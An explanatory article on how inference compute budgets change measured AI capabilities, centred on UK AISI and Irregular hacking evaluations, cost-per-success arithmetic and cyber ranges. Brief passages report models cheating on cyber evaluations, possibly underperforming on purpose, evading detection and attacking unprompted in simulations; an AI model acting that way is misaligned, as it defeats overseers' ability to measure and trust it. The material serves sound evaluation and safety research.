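# How inference compute budgets change the measured capabilities of AI systems

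## What an inference budget is and why a test score depends on it

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation that a trained AI model uses while it works on a task. It is distinct from training compute, which a developer uses to build the model. An inference budget is the limit that testers set on one attempt at a task, measured in text, steps, money or time. Models often solve more tasks when they may work for longer or try again, so a test score depends on the budget as well as the model. Two teams with different budgets can therefore publish different but accurate scores for the same model on the same tasks.

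The effect of budget on test scores matters for safety. If a model fails to break into a practice network, its developer would want to know whether the model lacks the skill or ran out of budget, because someone else may pay for a longer run.

### Tokens, attempts and harnesses

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Processing each token takes computation, and larger models need more of it. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a common type of model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (a number adjusted during training), plus an amount that grows with the length of the text the model is processing. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore performs roughly 16 billion operations per token, and one with 70 billion parameters about 140 billion. Many recent models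 also write out long reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take as much computation as any others.

An attempt, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete run of a model on one task. An attempt at a quiz question may be a single reply. Programming and hacking tasks require the model to act, but a model by itself only produces text, so testers wrap it in software called a harness, or scaffold. The harness runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the output, manages the model's memory and passes on the final answer. A turn is one cycle in which the model issues commands and the harness returns the output.

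At each turn the model typically rereads the record of the attempt so far, so the token count grows much faster than the amount of new text. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) count input, output and reasoning tokens together and estimate that a 250-turn limit on one software benchmark amounts to as many as 16 million tokens, or an average of 64,000 per turn, the length of a short novel.

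A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once. Some harnesses work around this limit with context compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary. The model then continues without any details the summary left out. Without compaction or a similar method, a large budget may not help, because the attempt ends when it reaches the limit.

### Four ways to cap an attempt

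A token cap is easy to enforce and works well for comparing two runs of one model, but it is less reliable for comparing different models. Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same page of code may come to more tokens for one model than for another, and a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one. Testers also differ in which tokens they count. Some limit only the tokens the model writes, which can be a small fraction of the total for an agent that repeatedly rereads its own record.

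A cap on turns doesn't limit how much a model does in each turn. A model may use a turn for a single short command or for pages of reasoning (McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call), so a turn limit favours models that reason at length per turn.

A budget measured in money is closest to what a customer or an attacker cares about. But prices change, so a claim that a model can do something "for under $10" is tied to the prices in a particular month. Which of two models scores higher can also depend on whether they are given equal attempts or equal money. On 300 real software issues, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent with one attempt per issue, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent. With five attempts per issue, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent, at a total cost of $10.80 compared with $39 for GPT-4o's single attempts.

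Finally, clock time depends on how fast the tester's servers are and how many there are. A hundred attempts run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, so a three-hour limit hardly restricts a team with enough machines.

These units can give quite different comparisons between models. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses a rough rule in which computation per token grows in proportion to a model's parameter count, price with about the 0.7th power of that count, and waiting time with about its square root. By this rule, a token from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 8.8 times as much computation as one from the 8-billion-parameter model, but costs only 4.6 times as much and takes only 3 times as long. Converting a published cap from one unit into another therefore involves some guesswork. Where a benchmark had only a time limit, McFadyen and colleagues measured how many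 tokens the models in their own runs had used by the time they would have reached that limit.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

Testers can use an inference budget serially, on one long attempt, or in parallel, on several independent attempts. *More compute, more capability*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, explains that a long attempt gives the model room to explore, notice a mistake and fix it. Separate attempts help because if the first takes a wrong approach, the second starts fresh.

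The arithmetic of parallel attempts is simple. Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p and k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt (p = 1%) and gets 100 attempts (k = 100), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%. A tester who ran the model once would most likely have recorded a failure.

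Because the tasks in a benchmark differ in difficulty, one has to calculate the chance of success for each task and then take the average, instead of putting the average p into the formula (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026, *More Bang for the Buck*). Suppose p is 1% on half the tasks and zero on the other half. On average, a hundred attempts per task then solve 32% of the tasks, a thousand solve almost 50%, and a million still solve 50%.

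In an example from Iyengar, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempts 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems, and succeeds in 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. Based on the measured success rate for each problem, ten attempts would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

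A model can still solve problems it almost never gets right if it has enough attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, Brown and colleagues found at least one right answer from this same model on 98.4% of their MATH problems. But progress is slow. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts on any single problem, but the average over many problems falls only as a power law, because very hard problems make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Halving those failures takes four times as many attempts if the exponent is 0.5, and about ten times as many if it is 0.3.

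How testers divide a shared budget among tasks also affects the result. Meir and colleagues give an example with eight problems and 120 attempts. A tester who stays with each problem until the model solves it gets stuck on the third and never reaches the rest, while one who moves on after every failure gets the easy problems solved first.

All of these figures count a task as solved if any attempt gives a right answer, but a user has to know which answer that is. Computer code may have tests to run, and a program can check a formal proof. For the MATH problems, Brown and colleagues tried two common ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote and a second model that scores the answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the best improvement in the share of right answers chosen was from 40.5% to 41.4%. They also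 raised the score of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, on MATH from 0.27% to 57% by sampling 10,000 times, but this doesn't mean that the model can usefully solve more than half of competition mathematics problems for a student.

Stroebl and colleagues (2024) stress in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that unreliable checks are also a problem, because unit tests and AI judges let some wrong answers through. Iyengar's formula for this situation has a ceiling equal to the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose the model with p = 1% is paired with a checker that accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker accepts 100 right and 495 wrong. A user who picks an accepted answer at random is right 17% of the time, and more attempts will not raise that rate.

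For dangerous capabilities, it is often easy to tell which attempts succeeded. An intruder who gets into a server knows it and can ignore the failed attempts, which only use computation and risk discovery. In such cases, the chance of at least one success across repeated attempts is a fair measure of how much the model helps.

### From game search to long-running agents

AI systems were using extra computation at the moment of use before chatbots. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017, called its neural network thousands of times to search through moves and countermoves, which Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes as a form of inference scaling. AlphaCode, a later DeepMind system for programming contests, kept improving with up to a million samples per problem, and in July 2024 Brown and colleagues measured the gains from repeated sampling across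 five kinds of task. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) reproduces the two charts from the announcement, which show that accuracy on a hard mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and with more computation used to answer. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a threefold to tenfold increase in compute for the main phase of training, though the gains often levelled off after a few orders of magnitude. OpenAI soon demonstrated o3 with 10,000 times the compute of its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. By 2026 AISI was running agents on budgets above 100 million tokens, and one model had used up to a billion on a single kind of programming task.

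### Elicitation and the capability curve

Giving a model a larger budget is one form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* mentions carefully written prompts and access to external tools as other examples. Testers may also improve the harness or train the model a little further. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the same model could do with better elicitation. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, includes guidance on allowing for such gaps.

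A model's test score can change greatly with its harness and inference budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites results from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software. Project Naptime then put the same model into a new harness, where it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The first increase came from the harness and the second from the larger budget. This is an extreme case, and scores on other benchmarks have risen more gradually as people learned to use a given model better.

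Testers can plot performance against budget to find out whether the budget is limiting a score. AISI calls this plot a capability curve. The budget axis is usually logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the budget by the same factor. Testers can draw the whole curve from one set of long runs by recording how much of the budget each run had used when it first succeeded.

If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because some of the attempts scored as failures when the cap cut them off would have succeeded with more budget. A plateau, where more budget no longer noticeably raises performance, is better evidence that the model has reached its limit under the given set-up. But McFadyen and colleagues point out that a turn cap or a timeout can also flatten a curve. A different harness might also lift the whole curve.

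Budgets affect a second popular measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. For example, a model with an 80% horizon of two hours succeeds on 80% of tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. Longer tasks tend to need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on them first, and results on these tasks determine how long the measured horizon is.

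### Showing that a capability exists and ruling it out

Much of the interest in these measurements comes from capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body, lists such policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One example it gives of a threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice commits its signatories to eliciting a model's capabilities as well as potential misusers could, and lists adjusting test-time compute as one possible measure.

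One genuine success is enough to show that a model has a capability, even if the prompts were clumsy or the budget small. Ruling a capability out is much harder, because a failure is weak evidence unless the testers tried at least as hard as the people who will later use the model. Under the formula for repeated attempts, if p, the chance of success per attempt, is 1%, a tester who makes ten attempts will see no success about nine times out of ten, while an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one. Ten straight failures don't rule out even a much higher success rate, since they would still happen about one time in twenty if p were 26%.

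Researchers disagree about how far better elicitation can close this gap. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on what a model might achieve in use. Barnett and Thiergart deny that tests can provide such a bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model fully. The two positions are closer on misuse by people. Redwood Research treats what a human adversary could get out of a model as a separate question from what the model might do once real use triggers dangerous behaviour, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle answer the first question by getting more out of the model than attackers can. Testers do have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that these are enough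 against a state with large resources. They also see no comparable way to bound an AI system that acts on its own and might underperform on purpose. Their earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The inference budget is an obvious assumption to include.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers decide how much effort is enough based on what the relevant adversaries could realistically afford and know how to do. It also recommends that they leave a margin for better techniques and consider putting an expiry date on the result. Falling prices are another reason for an expiry date. AISI notes that as the cost per token drops, many more people may be able to afford a capability that was prohibitively expensive during testing, without any change to the model.

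## The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests at small and large budgets

Testers usually cap the length of a hacking test to keep it affordable, and until late 2025 the caps seemed to make little difference to the results. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from mistakes and planned poorly over long attempts, so a larger budget mostly raised the cost of the test without improving the results. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allowed. AISI did this work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

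### Hacking challenges with 50 million tokens per attempt

AISI and Irregular each ran a selection of their own private hacking challenges on leading models, some released before November 2025 and some during that month. AISI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. This makes success easy to check. McFadyen and colleagues, who later reused AISI's data in their study of seven benchmarks, describe a suite of 71 such tasks with five attempts at each. The models got feedback on whether they had completed a task, but no hints about partial progress. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, while the hardest typically require ten or more years in the field.

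AISI allowed each attempt 50 million tokens in total, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used context compaction or something close to it.

Older and newer models both solved more with the larger budgets, and the newer ones gained more. In AISI's tests, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model's success rate goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need another 5.6 doublings to reach 60%, or about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. Tests with a small budget can therefore greatly understate what a model can do, but each further gain of the same size takes many more tokens to measure.

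Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. That would be about six tasks in a suite of 71, so the evidence from the top of the budget range rests on few problems. AISI says its samples are large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to determine exact success rates, and that the curves and any plateaus could shift with more data.

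Single attempts were cheap. Under the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. Irregular's average cost for 1,000 turns was under $1 on easier challenges and as much as $20 on medium and most hard ones, though a few hard challenges approached $100. Testing becomes expensive because attempts must be repeated. At AISI's average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 per model, and reliable figures on the hardest tasks require more than five attempts.

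AISI can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the harness, which includes the compaction that made the long attempts possible. AISI notes that models with the same type of harness gained different amounts, which suggests that the ability to use a large budget depends on the model. To measure the two effects separately, testers would have to run old and new models both with and without compaction.

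The results also come only from hacking tests, which favour extra compute because an agent can try something and see at once whether it worked. AISI later found that extra compute helps most where agents can check their work in this way and does little where feedback is weak. It had already noted in March that METR's results on software engineering might not show the same continued growth.

Successes also need checking, because a model that gets the flag through an unintended shortcut hasn't necessarily shown the skill the task was supposed to test. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A longer attempt may give a model more time to find a shortcut.

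A larger budget can raise all models' scores without changing how the models compare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, matched each of two Chinese open-weight models with the earlier closed model that performed most like it. With 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. Both matches stayed the same when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full suite of 96 tasks. So a small budget may be good enough to estimate how many months one group of models trails another, even if it gives a poor measure of what either group can do.

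### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that testers report the expected cost per success as well as the success rate, because attackers can keep trying after they fail. This cost is the total spent on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If attempts cost c on average and succeed with probability p, the expected cost per success is c / p. At $1 per attempt, a 1% success rate gives an expected cost of $100 per success, which many attackers can afford.

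Irregular reports results for two of its own challenges. In the first, which involved a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts at an average of $3.81 each, or $224 per success. In the second, which involved moving between machines in a network, the success rate was 4.16% and attempts cost an average of $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that testers should treat challenges like these as practically solved, because many attackers could afford the cost.

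Most of that money goes on failures. A successful attempt stops when the model reaches the goal, while a failed one often runs until it hits the limit. If a successful attempt costs s on average and a failed one costs f, then

cost per success = s + f × (1 − p) / p.

In the network challenge, each success came with about 23 failures. A successful attempt cost $7.15 on average, which implies that a failed one cost about $41.60, so nearly all of the $965 spent per success went to failed attempts. If every success had cost about $7.15, stopping all attempts at that point would have reduced the cost per success to about $172. But the tester could only have known where to stop after running the longer attempts.

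AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success at a range of budgets for some of their difficult challenges, and in both cases it fell and then rose as the budget grew. With a very small budget, nearly every attempt ends before the model can finish, so the tester pays for many attempts and gets few successes. A somewhat larger budget lets more attempts finish. Eventually, in most of the attempts still running, the model has made a fatal mistake, pursued a useless approach or met a problem it can't solve, and a larger budget only makes these failures more expensive.

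AISI suggests choosing the budget at the lowest point of this curve to avoid overspending. However, the budget with the lowest cost per success may not reveal the most capability. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of ten tasks, for a total of 100. Two attempts succeed after spending $2 each, 18 after $5, ten after $10 and six after $50, and the other 64 never succeed. The table shows what the tester would find with different spending caps.

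| Cap per attempt (invented) | Successful attempts out of 100 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $200 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | $494 | $24.70 |
| $10 | 30 | $894 | $29.80 |
| $50 | 36 | $3,694 | $102.61 |

The average cost per success is lowest, at $24.70, with a cap of $5, although the model succeeds almost twice as often with a cap of $50. Raising the cap from $5 to $10 brings ten more successes for another $400. The average rises because these additional successes cost $40 each.

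Suppose that the six late successes all came from two hard tasks that the model never solved more cheaply. A tester who settled on the $5 cap would report that the model could not do either task. At the $50 cap, the 20 attempts at those two tasks cost $1,000 and gave six successes, or about $167 each. An attacker who cared about those particular targets would find the larger budget well worth paying for. An average over many tasks can hide this, so the lowest point is better for estimating the cost of routine attacks than for ruling out a dangerous capability.

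The cost per success is also uncertain when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% could come from one success in 24 attempts. The usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would then run from about 0.1% to 21%, so at $40.18 per attempt, the true cost per success could be from about $190 to $38,000. If there are no successes, the cost per success can't be calculated. Irregular asks testers to report how much they spent before giving up in such cases, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one that a tester abandoned after $2.

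Irregular argues that cost matters most to criminals who attack many systems, can try again and lose little when they fail. A state-backed group targeting one specific system may get only a few attempts before someone notices, in which case the chance of success on each attempt matters more than the cost. A skilled group may also run its attempts more cheaply than the testers did, while an unskilled one may be unable to reproduce the testers' harness.

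In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) call measurements of peak attacking ability under generous budgets useful but incomplete, because in defenders' day-to-day work every reasoning step and every query to a monitoring system uses up part of a budget. Their objection is about what high-budget scores are useful for, so it is compatible with AISI's finding that a low-budget score can miss a capability.

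### How the budget changes the apparent pace of progress

AISI also uses time horizons to track how fast AI hacking ability improves. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, assigns each task the time a security expert would need. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's 80% time horizon from these times and the model's success rates. The 80% time horizon for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes.

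That figure assumes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI has kept so it can compare models from different years. With this cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above the trend.

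A few weeks later, AISI estimated the horizons again at different budgets. At the frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. For models released over the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

A larger budget steepens the trend only if it lengthens newer models' horizons by a larger factor than older models'. If every model's horizon grew by the same factor, the whole trend line would move up on the logarithmic scale, but its slope would stay the same. A slope that is 60% steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6. A hypothetical doubling time of four months would become two and a half, and horizons would grow about 28-fold in a year instead of eightfold. Two analysts with the same models and tasks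 could therefore give a government quite different forecasts because they chose different budget caps.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figures, though. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond any task the models attempted. AISI also said in May that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded so often that it couldn't calculate a horizon. The horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to the success rates drops to 80%, and if a model solves nearly every task, the data don't show where that drop is. The later estimates come from a penalised fit, a method that discourages extreme values, so the 14-hour figure probably depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

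How long a task takes humans is also a loose guide to how hard it is for models. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt even with 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six. GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The frontier horizon at 2.5 million tokens was about 2 hours, which suggests that failures on some shorter tasks lowered the estimate. The direction of the budget effect is well supported, since a capped attempt can't solve more than the same attempt allowed to continue. The size of the effect on the longest tasks is much less certain.

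### The Last Ones

Capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion may require dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged in a sequence. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The exercise has 32 steps, beginning after the attacker has gained a foothold and ending with the theft of protected data. AISI now estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete it.

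*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. At a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased performance by up to 59%. Folkerts and colleagues emphasise that the person running the model needs no particular technical skill to get this gain.

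The results for Opus 4.6 allow a rough comparison between a larger budget and a better model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens. A tenfold increase in budget therefore added about six steps, while a year and a half of new models added about eight at a fixed budget. If Opus 4.6 kept gaining six steps with every tenfold increase, it would need nearly 40 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, which would cost about $32,000 per attempt at the price AISI paid for its shorter runs. Mythos Preview, released about two months after Opus 4.6, completed the whole range with no more than 100 million tokens.

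Steps are an uneven measure of progress, however, because some take much longer than others. The best single attempt in the seven-model study completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%). Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert only about 6 hours, out of 14 for the whole range by their estimate at the time. The remaining ten steps accounted for more than half of the estimated time, so extending a straight line through the average step counts is a poor way to predict when a model will finish.

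Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, completing all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaging 22. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. No model had completed that range before, and the most recent models in the seven-model study had averaged fewer than two of its seven steps.

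AISI says that no model it tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who capped the budget at 10 million would have recorded steady progress on the early steps but no completed attack by any model, including those that could carry out the whole attack with a larger budget. A large budget was not always enough, though. Opus 4.6 never finished in ten attempts with 100 million tokens each.

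Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap too much for the completions alone to show that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better at The Last Ones than the first. For several older models, AISI made 10 or 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens but only five with up to 100 million. It tested the two oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million.

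AISI's reports also differ on whether the curves level off. The seven-model study found no plateau, and in April AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens and would probably continue to improve with more. When McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's data for five models, they found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens but that Sonnet 4.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview had levelled off. They suggest that Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at a step it couldn't manage, while Mythos Preview had already reached most of the steps. They counted a model as levelling off if it gained less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, and they had five attempts per model, so a few more attempts could change the classification.

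### Later models and cheaper runs

In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens and reached step 17 on average. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

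| Model | Token limit | Attempts | Average steps | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 10 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100 million | 10 | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 10 | 17 | 1 |

Kimi K3 averaged only one step more than Opus 4.6, but one of its attempts completed every step. A complete attempt matters most to someone worried about misuse, and either an average or a test with too few attempts can hide it. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, five attempts would include no completion 59% of the time.

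The price of a run varies much more than its length. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could make about 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far on this range as the older Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from the step counts whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

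The discount matters more on tasks that both models can solve. On the separate hacking challenges that both Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro solved on every attempt, the average cost per task was $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Success rates alone would not show this 45-fold difference in cost per success.

AISI's blog posts up to 26 October 2026 give no result on The Last Ones for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September. AISI's 28 September post about the model covers how often it carries out attacks in simulations without being asked. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes simulated network attacks, but on Irregular's own challenges, where the model averaged 100%, compared with 94% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A larger budget can't raise a score of 100%, so measuring the effect of budget on the newest models will require harder challenges.

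### Long attacks without defenders

The Last Ones range has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes from Mythos Preview's results that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model could do the same to a well-defended one.

This limitation particularly affects the budget curve, because a longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it. Suppose defenders had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of catching an attacker during each million tokens of activity. The attacker would then have a 55% chance of getting through 30 million tokens unnoticed, but only a 13% chance of getting through 100 million. Extra budget would then help much less than it does in AISI's range, and beyond some point continuing an attack could be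 worse than starting again on another target. But much of a model's budget may go to reasoning that defenders can't see, in which case the token count overstates the attacker's exposure.

Tests with some defences in place give mixed results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, found that leading systems could alter their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines, but left warning signs when they faced them. Their results also varied widely between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of the challenges in evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had improved on the other types of challenge. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI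 is now building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would let it measure how much of the gain from a large budget remains against an active defence.

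## One protocol applied to seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI examined whether larger budgets help as much with other tasks as they do with hacking. They tested models on software, mathematics, medicine and academic questions under one set of rules, then added AISI's existing data from its capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones.

### Six models and up to 999 answers per attempt

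The new tests covered three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model worked on five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench 2.0: 86 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 problems from real software projects
- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems from the benchmark's public set
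- HealthBench Hard: 100 conversations about health, with answers graded against checklists that physicians wrote
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 expert-level questions from many academic fields

The cap on each attempt was 30 million tokens for SWE-Bench Pro, 5 million for Humanity's Last Exam and 10 million for the other three. All six models used the same harness, which compacted each attempt's record once it passed 130,000 tokens.

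In most published tests, an attempt ends when the model submits an answer. In this protocol, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and after each one a message invited it to refine the answer or try something quite different. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, the harness reported whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the attempt ended with the first fully correct answer. In the other five, the harness confirmed only that it had saved the answer. To cut off unproductive loops, a second AI model ended an attempt when it judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

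The repeated-answer rule ended far more attempts than the token caps did. Without feedback, it ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third ran out of tokens. A flat curve on the other four benchmarks therefore mostly means that the models stopped producing new answers, not that they used millions more tokens without improving.

### The cumulative success curve

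For each attempt i, let s_i be 1 if any submitted answer was right and 0 if none was. On HealthBench, s_i is the highest score that any answer received. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The cumulative success curve at t tokens is the average over all N attempts, counting only the scores reached by then:

S(t) = (1/N) × (the sum of s_i over all attempts with κ_i ≤ t).

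Suppose a model makes five attempts at one task, each capped at 10 million tokens. Three attempts first reach a right answer after 0.4 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens, and the other two fail. The curve then stands at 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

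slope at the cap = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2),

where y is the score in percentage points. Dividing by log10(2), which is about 0.301, turns the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase in budget. In the example, the slope is 20 / 0.301, or about 66 points. As with The Last Ones, a curve counts as a plateau if its slope is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

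On a small benchmark, one late success is enough to keep a curve out of that category. Each FrontierMath curve (one model, with or without feedback) is based on 60 attempts, so a single success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. On TerminalBench, with 430 attempts per curve, two late successes are enough.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

Readers often can't find out what budget a published score relied on. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for the benchmarks in their study, including developers' model reports and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token limit, 77% no time limit and 93% no limit on turns. For each benchmark, they chose a typical budget based on the sources that did give limits, using the top of the range where those limits varied. The table shows how much the average score rose between that budget and their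 own cap. The last column, calculated from the others, adjusts for how much they raised the budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
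| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

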